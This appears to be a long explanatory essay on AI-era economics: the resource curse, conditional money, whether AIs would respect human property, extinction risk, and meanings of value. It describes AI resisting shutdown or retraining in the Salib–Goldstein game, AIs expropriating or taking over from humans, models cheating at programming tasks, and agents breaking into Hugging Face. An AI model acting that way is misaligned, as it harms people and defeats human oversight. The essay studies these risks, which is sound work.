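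Eibl and Hertog think the difference depends on what rulers must do to stay in power. Sultan Qaboos of Oman took power in 1970, during a Marxist-led rebellion in the south, so he had a strong reason to win people over with clinics and schools. His example shows that rulers with oil money don't always neglect their people. But if he was generous because he feared revolt, a ruler with a robot army may have less reason to be.

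Researchers disagree about how real the resource curse is. Oil states tend to be less democratic than other countries, but bad government may leave a country with little besides oil to sell. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's 2011 study of countries over long periods found no general tendency for resource dependence to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that oil did begin to hinder democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and kept more of the profits. If they are right, it matters whether the state itself collects the money. After AGI, the money might go to private companies first, and the state would have to tax them.

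A study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the best-known case. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden points out that before Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, reliable courts and a critical press. He doubts that countries in a very different position could easily copy Norway.

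Norway is also a weaker test than it looks. Oil provides only about 30 percent of its government's revenue, compared with about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, so Norway still depends on its workers. Even Saudi Arabia needs people to run its oil industry, police and army. Oil will also run out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and train people for them. An AGI state would have much less reason to do so.

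### Reasons for rulers to stay generous

People who lost their jobs would not automatically lose their votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that they could still elect representatives and regulate AI. Political rights can last long after the original reasons for them have gone. Noblemen once sat in the English parliament because kings needed their money and knights, and most hereditary peers kept their seats in the House of Lords until 1999.

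But those peers were wealthy and well connected. The US Constitution had protected Black men's right to vote since 1870, and the southern states took it away in practice because nobody with enough power stopped them. Voting can also continue without deciding much. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar imagines elections won by whoever offers the nicest material benefits, while a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment. Voters accept this because they are getting richer, and they would find out how little power they had only if the benefits stopped.

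Supporting the population would also take a smaller share of output. If output rose a hundredfold and the population stayed the same, a ruler could give everyone today's average income for 1 percent of output. A ruler with even a little goodwill might do it. 80,000 Hours adds that rulers who were sure of staying in power would have less reason to censor or torture people, though it doesn't find these arguments especially compelling. But rulers that secure would also face no penalty for neglecting people. Supporting people could also still require a lot of land. Farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, which a ruler might prefer to cover with solar panels, although machines might grow the same food in less space.

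Competition between states used to help ordinary people. Duvenaud argues that schooling and the vote gave some countries stronger armies and richer economies. After AGI, competition could work against people, because money spent on them can't be spent on machines. How much this matters depends on how generous a country is. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, reinvest everything they don't give to their people, and earn 30 percent a year from their machines. If one gives its people 1 percent of this income and the other gives nothing, the more generous country's economy is only about 4 or 5 percent smaller after 20 years. If it gives them 20 percent, its rival's economy ends up about 2.6 times as large as its own. Competition might therefore limit how generous a country could be, but it would hardly force a country to let people starve.

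People might also try to move to a country that would treat them better. Drago and Laine doubt that many countries would admit them, since the main economic reason to accept immigrants is their labour. A rival state could still shelter a few exiles or publicise abuses, which nobody could do under a single world government.

### Money that needs permission

A regime that no longer needed its people could keep prices and banks but control what each person was allowed to buy. Governments and companies have restricted what people could buy with their money before, and not always to oppress them. When Britain began rationing clothes in June 1941, shoppers needed coupons as well as money. Each person got 66 coupons a year, and a man's suit took 26. A rich man who had used up his coupons couldn't legally buy a suit at any price. Most people accepted this because it divided scarce cloth more equally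 than money alone would have.

Some American coal companies paid miners partly in scrip, which was tokens or paper that only the company store had to accept, so a miner could earn plenty of it and still have nothing to spend elsewhere. The economist Price Fishback found that company stores mostly charged about as much as nearby independent shops, partly because mines competed for workers and a miner could leave. After AGI, nobody would be competing for the miner's labor, so companies would lose that reason to keep prices down.

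A government can quickly withdraw people's permission to use their money. In February 2022, the Canadian government used emergency powers to have banks freeze more than 200 accounts linked to protesters who were blocking roads with lorries. The individual freezes didn't need court approval. The owners still had dollars in their accounts but couldn't use them to pay rent or buy food. The banks soon released most of the accounts, and in 2024 a federal court ruled that the government had not been justified in using those powers. People under a suppressive regime might not have a court to appeal to.

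AI could make such controls much more detailed by checking every payment against what the rulers knew about the buyer. A person with a million dollars might be allowed to buy food and films but not computing power or a train ticket to the capital. Ordinary money works well partly because a shopkeeper doesn't need to know whose dollar it is. If every purchase needed permission, a loyal supporter could buy more with the same money than a critic could.

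The same would be true of savings. Suppose a share pays $10,000 a year and investors want a return of 5 percent. If the payments are certain, the share is worth $200,000. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that the rulers will cancel the payments for good, it is worth about $95,000. For a known critic who faces a 20 percent chance, it is worth about $32,000. The critic could sell the share for much more to someone the rulers favour, unless the rulers had to approve the sale.

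*Automation and Political Power* suggests having several independent payers, such as different countries or separate trusts, each provide part of a person's income, so that no single payer could leave them with nothing. If five bodies each paid a fifth, a person cut off by one would lose only 20 percent of their income. But the payers would have to be independent in practice, because a regime that controlled the banks could block all five payments.

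## Whether AI systems would respect human property

Rulers can decide whose savings count because banks and police obey them. If AI systems became strong enough to ignore everyone's orders, including the rulers', no human owner could enforce a claim against them. An AI like that might still leave people's land and shares alone, either because it wanted to or because it would lose too much by taking them. The second reason matters most if the AI isn't aligned, since people couldn't then rely on its goodwill.

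### A country to retire in

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law To Values* that people should worry less about giving robots the right values and more about sharing a good system of law with them. He compared living among robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson expected that if robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people's savings would buy them a comfortable life in a much richer world.

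The comparison leaves out some of the protections real retirees have. A country that robbed foreign retirees would lose the money they spend there and might anger their home governments. People living among far more capable robots would have no home government to turn to.

One of Hanson's readers objected that engineers who can make robots obey the law can presumably give them other good values too. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* adds that an AI that wanted people to be happy would in principle be far better for them than one that only traded with them. Law is more useful as a safeguard in case engineers get the values wrong.

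Other readers asked why robots wouldn't exterminate people. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson replied with a passage from an essay he wrote in 1994. He argued that short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they know that blond people might be killed next week, and nobody can tell where the killing would end. Short people also have tall friends. He accepted that violence is more common between groups that live apart.

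### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi makes a fuller version of this argument in *The case for AI property rights*. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and they would win any war that followed. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would see that their own property could be taken next. People would then work and invest less, as Russians did under War Communism.

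Assadi sees secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that people follow because they expect others to follow it. Drivers in France stay on the right for the same reason, whether or not they like each other. If he is correct, people wouldn't need to be useful or well liked to keep their property, because AIs would respect it to protect their own.

The AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* describes how AIs might be deterred from taking human property. In Assadi's example, humans are the least capable group, followed by weak, medium and strong AIs. If the stronger AIs took humans' property because humans no longer did useful work, the weak AIs would expect the same treatment once newer models made them obsolete. The strong AIs might never become obsolete, but the weaker AIs they employed might go on strike or demand higher pay.

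The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that the strong AIs could seize the weak ones' computers and run more copies of themselves, which no human conqueror can do. Assadi answered that the weak AIs might destroy their own computers first. Small, cheap models may also remain the best choice for simple jobs, in which case the strong AIs would have to build new ones.

This works only if AIs own something. Assadi would let AIs with stable goals earn wages, refuse work, and hold shares and land. A company could then recover the cost of training an AI only if the AI chose to hand over some of its wages, which would give the company a strong reason to align it. Filan asked whether this was a proposal to pause AI, since few companies would pay to build a worker that could keep its earnings. Assadi replied that it would act as a pause only if alignment was hard, and that the law could also give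 the developer a fixed share of the wages.

An AI that reliably gave its wages to its creators could probably also learn not to take people's houses. Assadi accepts that property rights would add little if companies could keep AIs aligned forever. But he expects later generations of AI to drift from the values of the first, and wants the property system to be in place by then.

### A prisoner's dilemma under today's law

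The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want to give AIs property rights, but for a different reason. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), their article in the Virginia Law Review, models humans and AIs as two players in a game. It focuses on AIs of moderate power, which people can't reliably control but which could still lose a war.

Under today's law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent, the company will want to switch the first AI off or retrain it. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist, and the government would help the company overcome that resistance. Each side can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own projects.

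| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other.

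The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order matters, and that order depends on the assumption that attacking is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A legal right not to be deleted might help a little. Humans could still make the AI work for them but would have to treat it better, so the AI might get 1,500 and humans 3,500. Both would prefer this to fighting. But the arrangement would fail if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI would still need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the AI alone, but there would be only 3,999 to share. The AI might also doubt that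 people would respect a right that left them so much worse off.

Humans and AI systems could not simply sign a contract not to attack each other, because if either side broke it, there might be no court left to enforce it.

### How contracts could change the game

Courts can enforce smaller deals, however. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own purposes. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than 5,000, which is more than it could get from a successful attack.

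Salib and Goldstein leave out of their model that people and AIs may value later gains less than earlier ones. They say that including this would generally just mean more trades were needed, but it could matter more than that. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, one trade a day forever is worth about 22,000 today, but one trade a week forever is worth only about 3,200, which is less than the value of a successful attack. The model's conclusion therefore depends on humans and AIs trading often or in large amounts.

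Even if both sides would gain more from peace, each needs to trust the other. An AI that trades with humans who are about to attack gets nothing. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it does better by trading only if it thinks humans are more than 50 percent likely to trade too. If trade is worth 10,000, a 17 percent chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs legal rights could help by publicly signaling that people intend to trade.

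There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In one experiment that Salib and Goldstein cite, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But those investors could expect to keep trading with people much like themselves, whereas humans might soon have little that an AI wanted.

The argument depends on human work staying valuable to AIs, and Salib and Goldstein expect it to do so for longer than many people think because of comparative advantage. If chips are scarce, an AI might hire people to maintain its servers, since people don't need chips to live. But if energy is scarce, the AI would do better to seize the power stations and let people starve. Restrepo and Barnett have a similar disagreement about future wages, but here people's lives depend on the answer as well as their pay.

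Assadi's argument doesn't require AIs to want human workers, but it does require many AIs that worry about each other. Salib and Goldstein's argument could work with only one AI.

AIs could also use their new wealth to buy weapons or become more capable. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny them any right to improve or copy themselves without oversight, or to keep their activities fully private. They think rights would make little difference to weak AIs, which people can control anyway, or to extremely powerful ones, which would have nothing to fear or gain from people. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, which supports similar rights, admits that granting these rights in response to signs of misalignment looks risky and would probably be very unpopular.

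### How costly expropriation would have to be

*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* says that, at first glance, an AI able to take people's property would do so if the property was worth more than the cost of stealing it plus the value of whatever its owners would have produced. None of these writers says how high the cost would need to be to deter theft, but a simple illustration, not taken from their work, gives an idea.

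Suppose humans hold a share h of all wealth and AIs hold the rest, 1 − h. If the AIs take everything, they gain h. But the damage to trust and investment costs them a fraction q of what they already had, so they lose q × (1 − h). If they care only about their total wealth, they refrain when:

q > h ÷ (1 − h)

| Humans' share of wealth (h) | Loss that would deter AIs (q) |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 100% |
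| 10% | more than 11% |
| 1% | more than 1% |

People would be safer if they owned a small share of a large economy, because seizing their property would hardly be worth the disruption. If people owned half the economy or more, AIs wouldn't be deterred even by losing everything they already had, because the property they seized would be worth at least as much.

This is a problem for Assadi's argument, because people and their companies now own almost everything. If AIs could take property by force before they owned much themselves, fear of losing their own wouldn't stop them. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but they had no property to lose, so the incident is very weak evidence of how AIs that owned property would behave.

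The risk of failure could also deter AIs from seizing human property. Suppose they hold 90 percent of all wealth, would lose it all if an attack failed, and would do no damage if it succeeded. They would be risking 90 percent to gain the other 10, so attacking would raise their expected wealth only if they had more than a 90 percent chance of winning. If they held 99 percent, they would need more than a 99 percent chance. That would stop a cautious AI unless it was vastly more powerful than people.

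The calculation treats AIs as a single group, but one AI might seize a mine and keep all of it while the damage to confidence fell on everyone else. Other AIs would then have to punish it, as police punish thieves today.

### One AI or many

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to arguments of this kind in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a single AI might pull ahead of its rivals and control the world, or several AIs might agree to build a joint successor that pursued a mixture of their goals. In either case, no other AI would be left to worry that its property would be taken next.

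Assadi agrees that his argument would fail if this happened, but considers it unlikely. The danger is greatest if AI can improve its own software very quickly. One model of this process uses a number r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up by itself if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Assadi thinks there is perhaps a 50 percent chance that r has recently been above 1. But AI companies were also adding chips and data then, and a very fast takeoff would leave no time to get more of either. At the start of 2026, he put the chance of such a takeoff at 5 to 10 percent.

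He expects AIs to enter the economy gradually because their abilities are uneven. A model may solve olympiad problems and still struggle to book a flight, so it needs to work with people and with other models. By the time it could do without them, it would own property under human law and have contracts with many other owners. A slow transition would also give AIs time to build wealth, which seems necessary based on the table.

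If AIs and people spread into space, fear of being next might weaken again, because other owners can't react to a theft they haven't heard about. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if somebody conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years.

### Whether AIs could single out humans

Even if there were many AIs, they might respect each other's property and ignore ours. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that the farmer will steal from the neighbours. *On Owning Galaxies*, a post arguing against the idea that today's shareholders will one day own galaxies, similarly predicts that AIs will develop their own property system that doesn't include people.

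Yudkowsky and Soares also think AIs could find better ways to trust each other than watching how each one treats humans. They might inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a third AI to enforce their agreements. People couldn't safely join such deals, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one meant to cheat them. Assadi doubts that AIs would find this easy either, because neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside, and one party could hide a back door in the jointly built AI.

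He also thinks differences in ability needn't stop people from taking part. A man who sells ice cream on the beach doesn't understand Amazon's software or legal structure, but Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. This comparison is weak because both live under a government much stronger than Amazon. If Amazon commanded the police and the army, the ice cream seller's position would be more like the one people might be in with AI.

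Filan argued that if it were rational to treat weaker creatures well in order to set an example, people who expect powerful AI should stop eating pork, and most haven't. Assadi replied that animals don't themselves follow rules about property or killing, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might judge them, whereas AIs would know that better AIs were coming. That is a real difference, but Filan noted that most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarians, even though they have certainly thought about how AIs might judge them.

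If humans lost their property, other AIs might conclude that owners lose their property when they stop being useful, which would give every AI that could become obsolete reason to worry. But if they concluded that only humans lose their property, no AI would have reason to worry, because an AI can't turn into a human. Assadi fears that denying AIs rights would push them towards the second conclusion, since all of them would then have the same grievance against people.

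### Tasmania, the Cherokee and British India

Conquerors have often been much stronger than the people they conquered, and what they took has varied.

British settlers took almost everything from the Aboriginal people of Tasmania. The settlers arrived in 1803, and within about thirty years violence and disease had killed most of the several thousand Aboriginal people who lived there. The government moved most of the survivors, about 200 people, to Flinders Island, where many more died. The colony's agent, George Augustus Robinson, had negotiated with them and persuaded many to leave with promises that the government didn't keep. Thousands of Tasmanians today are descended from Aboriginal people who survived. Assadi calls Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything served the conquerors' interests, and says the British had no authorities to negotiate with. But the two sides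 could negotiate, and the weaker side still had no way to enforce a deal.

The Cherokee were in a much better legal position. They had treaties with the United States, and by the late 1820s they had a written constitution, a newspaper and many settled farms. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia gave the land away to white settlers by lottery anyway, and in 1838 and 1839 federal troops drove out about 16,000 people, roughly 4,000 of whom died. Assadi blames racist ideology and a lack of police to keep settlers out. He argues that the removal harmed Americans too, because other Native nations then trusted US offers less, which made later wars worse.

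He may be right about the cost, but it didn't prevent the removal. White Georgians also don't seem to have worried that they would be next. They could see who was losing land and who was winning it, and their own titles remained as good as before. This is probably the best historical evidence that a powerful group can exclude another from its property system without destroying it. The Cherokee had also spent decades becoming part of the American economy, the kind of gradual integration Assadi hopes will protect people from AI.

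British rule in India supports Assadi better. The British didn't confiscate all property, and some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. They needed Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, and taking everything would have made the country much harder to govern. Superintelligent AIs might not need people in any of these roles.

Expropriating one group can also frighten others. Salib and Goldstein cite a history of Portugal, where the Inquisition confiscated the wealth of merchants with Jewish ancestry. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese, since they couldn't collect a debt from someone in prison. The damage to trade was probably large, yet the Inquisition lasted almost three centuries.

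### Losing property slowly

A powerful group can also take a great deal without abolishing property, as the British did in Bengal. In 1765 the East India Company gained the right to collect land taxes there. Landowners kept their land but lost much of the income from it, and the company spent part of the revenue on Indian goods to sell in Britain.

AIs could do the same to people. An annual tax of 3 percent levied only on human wealth would leave people after a century with about 5 percent of what they would otherwise have had. The tax would be legal if AIs, or politicians who depended on them, wrote the law. It would also make others less afraid of being next than an overnight seizure of all human property would, because everyone would notice the seizure, while governments change tax rates all the time and few investors would see a rise from 2 to 3 percent as the end of property. In terms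 of the illustration, AIs could get most of h while keeping q close to zero.

People need not fear every tax as expropriation. Zvi notes that Trammell and Patel expect property rights to last but also call for heavy taxes on wealth, which he describes as the "nice" case of not respecting private property. A tax that paid for everyone's basic income would be very different from one that paid for more data centres, though an owner would lose the same amount.

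AIs might not even need taxes to take people's property. *On Owning Galaxies* suggests that an advanced AI could persuade people to sign it away in legally valid contracts. Courts sometimes cancel contracts when one side has badly exploited the other, but a judge might not be able to tell how a superintelligence had persuaded somebody.

The same pressure could work through bargaining. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect 40 percent from fighting, so both do better under a peaceful split that gives each more than that. But if AIs had a 99 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 percent, they could expect about 98 percent from fighting and would accept peace only if people gave up nearly everything.

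### Whose claims an aligned AI would honour

Even an aligned AI might not protect today's owners, because it could be aligned with somebody else's goals. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that an AI acting in humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took charge. It might divide everything equally, and then a person with no shares would gain and a billionaire would lose almost everything.

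The blogger Scott Alexander replied under the post that companies aren't trying to build AI of that kind, but instead write a specification for the AI's behavior and train it to comply. Alexander expects future specifications to require the AI to serve its users, obey national law, and defer to something like a corporate board, which might later include the government. Existing owners would have considerable influence over such a document, and there would be little time to replace it before superintelligence arrived. Money could then stay valuable simply because nobody had changed the rules.

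Property could plausibly survive this way, but only if the training works much better than it does now. Another commenter pointed out that models still cheat at programming tasks, and Alexander agreed that they don't yet follow their specifications fully. The specification could also favour the company over everyone else, or a ruler could rewrite it.

An AI that obeyed property law might not defend it. According to the same discussion, OpenAI instructs its models in its specification not to enforce laws or morality. A model that followed this rule might refuse to steal a family's house but do nothing to stop another AI from stealing it.

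Even a perfectly law-abiding AI would have to follow a particular version of the law. Suppose a farm in Georgia stands on land that the state took from the Cherokee in 1832 and gave away by lottery. An AI that followed today's land register would protect the farmer. An AI that based ownership on how people had acquired their property might return the land to the Cherokee, and one that based it only on need might give the land to somebody who had never owned any.

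## Human extinction and the meaning of economic value

Every version of property law that an AI might follow assumes that people still exist to own things. If AI killed everyone, the farm in Georgia would have neither a farmer nor a rival claimant. Machines might go on mining, building and trading, so extinction might not end the economy. Whether such an economy would be worth anything depends on what "value" means.

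### Why some people expect extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares's book starts its argument from how companies make AI. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that engineers don't write an AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system gives good answers, and they can't tell from the numbers what it will pursue in new situations. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it led them to high-energy food, and people then invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI trained to be helpful to end up with goals just as far from what its makers intended.

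A superintelligence with such goals would use land, energy and materials that people need to live. It could do this without hating anyone, just as people clear forests for farmland without hating the orangutans living there. Sam Altman made a similar point in a blog post quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). People could also cause extinction, for example by using AI to design a virus.

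Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares's book proves its case. Alignment may be easier than the analogy with evolution suggests, because engineers can pause training, test the system and change it, and they could use today's AI to help align the next generation. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus adds that even a misaligned AI might lose a conflict with humanity, since it would face billions of people and perhaps billions of other AIs.

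Kraus also thinks the world would react sooner than the book assumes. In the book's story, an AI called Sable starts a plague and nobody suspects that AI is responsible. People found out when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but those agents were far less capable than Sable. Kraus concludes that nobody knows how likely extinction is, and that even a small chance is arguably too high.

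### Three meanings of value

Exchange value is the rate at which agents trade one thing for another. If a robot trades for ten tonnes of steel, its exchange value is ten tonnes of steel. Economic value is the most that somebody would give up for a thing, whether or not anyone sells it. Nobody would buy a stranger's family photographs, but their owner might give up a great deal to keep them. Moral value here depends on whether anyone's life goes well. Smokers would often pay more than the price of cigarettes, but smoking may still make their lives worse.

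Price, preference and welfare often go together in ordinary life. A hungry person who buys bread pays a price, wants the bread more than the money, and is better off for eating it. Without people, each could exist without the others.

| After humans are gone | Exchange value | Economic value | Moral value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories that run but never trade | None | None | None |
| AIs that trade but feel nothing | Yes | Only if an AI's goals count as wants | None |
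| Conscious minds that trade | Yes | Yes | Depends on how their lives go |

The last column leaves out animals. Some might do well without people, unless the machines covered their habitats with solar panels.

### Factories on an empty planet

Suppose a pandemic kills everyone, but robots keep digging ore, making steel and filling warehouses with bicycles. A bicycle might still be labeled $300, but nobody could buy it. The software that ran the factories might also keep calculating shadow prices. In the earlier example of an AI planner, a unit of electricity was worth 10 points because of what people would get from another bicycle or lamp. The software could keep assigning it 10 points for centuries, even though nobody would be left to use either one.

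The factories' output could even grow. The extinction line on the Dallas Fed's chart falls to zero, but it shows output per person, and a count of bicycles would keep rising. A visitor could learn from that count how well the machines worked, but not whether the bicycles were any use.

### AIs that keep trading

In *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a superintelligent program. An automated investment fund then buys the shares, and the company starts selling to other companies that need batteries for their lorries. Each change raises profits. If every company did the same, automated banks would lend to automated factories that sold to each other, and the economy could build roads and reach other planets without serving anyone.

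In Alexander's simplest version, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. They trade these products, so the pair could grow for as long as they found ore.

He also gives reasons why this might never happen. The first companies have to sell to people, and later ones sell to companies that sell to people, so a closed loop would form only by accident or because somebody paid for it. People would also own the shares, even if through many layers of automated funds. But if each of a hundred layers of companies slightly misjudged what the next layer wanted, the last might be doing something nobody wanted. *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016) adds that robots can't multiply without permission if people own the iron ore. That works only while somebody enforces the ownership, and if everyone were dead, the first machine to reach the ore could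 take it.

The companies might cause the extinction themselves. Alexander points out that a program's instruction to maximise shareholder value doesn't include keeping the shareholders alive. He doesn't predict any of this, because he expects superintelligence to arrive too suddenly for a whole economy to form around it.

Still, the loop shows that money doesn't need people. If the steel company needed robots in March but the robot company didn't need steel until June, they could use tokens to record who owed what. Kocherlakota argues that money is a form of memory, and machines can keep such records. The companies could also quote prices in the tokens and save them for later. The tokens would perform all three of money's usual functions, and both companies' accounts might show a profit every year.

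It is less clear whether the steel would have economic value. The steel company will give up ten tonnes for a robot but not twenty, and for many economists that is enough to say it has preferences. A chess program also gives up a pawn to save its queen, but if nothing matters to the program, it doesn't lose anything in the way a person does when they give up a holiday.

### Hanson's trading minds

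Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy whose workers are "ems", computer simulations of particular human brains, which think and feel as people do if the simulation is good enough. According to Slate Star Codex's review, ems would earn very little because an employer who needs a thousand programmers could copy the best one a thousand times. Wages would then fall to the cost of renting the computer that runs each copy.

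Money would matter a great deal to ems, because a claim on future wealth would buy them time to live. In the review's example, running an em at normal speed costs $100 a year, and one em has saved $10. Invested at 1 percent, the savings pay 10 cents a year, which is enough to run the em at a thousandth of normal speed forever. At that speed, it would experience about one week every twenty years.

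Hanson doesn't predict human extinction. He told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that people would have to retire but would collectively be rich, at least at first. If people died out later and the ems (computer emulations of human brains) went on, the economy would still have someone to serve.

Alexander doubts that this would last. Employers would prefer ems with no interest in sex, leisure or anything except the task, and he sees little difference between a world of such workers and one of steel and mining robots. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that people already admire workaholics, and that breaks, friendships and wandering thoughts make workers more productive, so competition might preserve them. His argument is plausible for the early period he describes, when ems are still close copies of people, but weaker once engineers can redesign a mind from scratch.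 Hanson offers no assurances about the long term.

### A rich society with nobody in it

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how such a redesign could end. Simulated people start to buy skills instead of having them. One hires an arithmetic program to do its accounts, then a language program to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive program to manage its life. Those who do everything themselves lose business to more efficient rivals. Eventually the economy consists of specialised modules, perhaps none of them conscious.

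Bostrom calls the result an uninhabited society. It might be far richer and more technologically advanced than ours, but "there would be nobody there to benefit from it". He doesn't object to silicon replacing neurons, since a conscious machine's welfare could matter as much as a person's. In a milder version he considers, the workers are conscious but spend all their time on dull, repetitive work, having lost humour, love and play because these are no longer economically useful.

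An economy of unconscious machines would be hard to recognise from economic statistics. Output, prices and profits could look the same whether the traders were conscious or not, and nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines. Competition wouldn't replace the unconscious machines with conscious ones either, because an unconscious system that did the same work more cheaply would win the contract.

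Some philosophers think a world can have value without anyone to experience it. In 1903 G. E. Moore argued that a beautiful world would be better than a heap of filth even if no one ever saw either. But his argument would only be a reason to value any beauty the machines created, not their trade or profits.

If conscious AIs killed eight billion people and then lived wonderful lives, the future might contain a great deal of moral value, but that would not fully make up for the deaths. This objection would not apply if AIs replaced humans peacefully over many generations.

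### Flourishing instead of price

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* proposes that economists should stop treating price as the main measure of value, even while humans still exist. In the paper, Keyun Ruan of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program defines value as what something adds to the lasting ability of people and communities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. Health, relationships, meaning and freedom of choice all count, as does who benefits. Price, profit and GDP remain useful, but only as partial signals of value.

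How much value a company creates depends on what would have happened without it. If an AI company earns $1 billion by taking customers from an equally good rival, it has captured value without creating much. If it gives away a cure for malaria, it earns nothing from the cure but creates enormous value. Ruan also rejects unlimited trade-offs. A large gain in entertainment can't compensate for destroying a community's health or freedom, however much people would pay for the entertainment.

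On this measure, the bicycles in the warehouse and the profits of the steel company are worth nothing. As the theory stands, a civilisation of happy ems would also be worth nothing, because Ruan begins with people and the planet and doesn't assume that AI systems are conscious. Ruan says that credible evidence of consciousness in AI systems would require an explicit revision of the theory.

The theory gives sensible answers about the extreme cases, but so would almost any view on which it matters how lives go. It helps less with difficult choices because Ruan deliberately leaves the weights to later public decisions. A government could use the theory to identify what to consider when deciding whether to accept a 5 percent risk of extinction in return for curing most diseases, but not to settle the decision.

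### How much risk growth could justify

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) puts numbers on that choice in *The A.I. Dilemma*. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, this comes to $250,000 a year, about six times the average American's annual consumption.

In a simple version of the problem, AI either kills everyone at once or raises everyone's consumption tenfold for good. Utility is a number for how good a year of life is, with death at zero. If today's consumption c is 1 and a year of life is worth six years' consumption, two standard formulas are:

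log utility: u = 6 + ln(c)

risk aversion of 2: u = 7 − 1/c

Both give today's life a score of 6. They differ in how quickly extra money loses its importance. When consumption doubles, another dollar does half as much good under log utility and a quarter as much with risk aversion of 2. People should accept the gamble if the chance of survival times the new score is more than 6, so the highest acceptable risk is:

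1 − 6 ÷ (new score)

| Rise in consumption | Score, log utility | Highest risk | Score, risk aversion of 2 | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 8.3 | 28% | 6.9 | 13% |
| 100 times | 10.6 | 43% | 6.99 | 14% |
| A million times | 19.8 | 70% | just under 7 | 14% |

With risk aversion of 2, the score stays below 7 however rich people become. People would be risking the 6 points they already have to gain less than 1 more, which isn't worthwhile if the chance of extinction is above one in seven, or about 14 percent. Under log utility the score has no upper limit, so enough wealth could justify almost any risk.

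In Jones's first model, society chooses how long to run the AI. In his example, consumption grows 10 percent a year while the AI runs, and there is a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss of life from another year of AI would then equal the value of the added growth. With log utility, society reaches that point after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With risk aversion of 2, it should stop after only four and a half years, with a 57 percent rise in consumption and a 4 percent total risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, society shouldn't start at all under either utility function. Jones says he made these risks up for illustration, and the results depend heavily on them.

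In a second model, the risk comes all at once and the economy would grow 2 percent a year without AI. Society therefore gives up less by refusing AI.

| Highest acceptable risk | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost log utility | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Risk aversion of 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Risk aversion of 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

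With exactly log utility, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and notes that much of economics uses a risk aversion above 1. A utility formula that economists fitted to choices about savings or insurance may also be unreliable for incomes a million times larger than anyone's today.

### Longer lives and future generations

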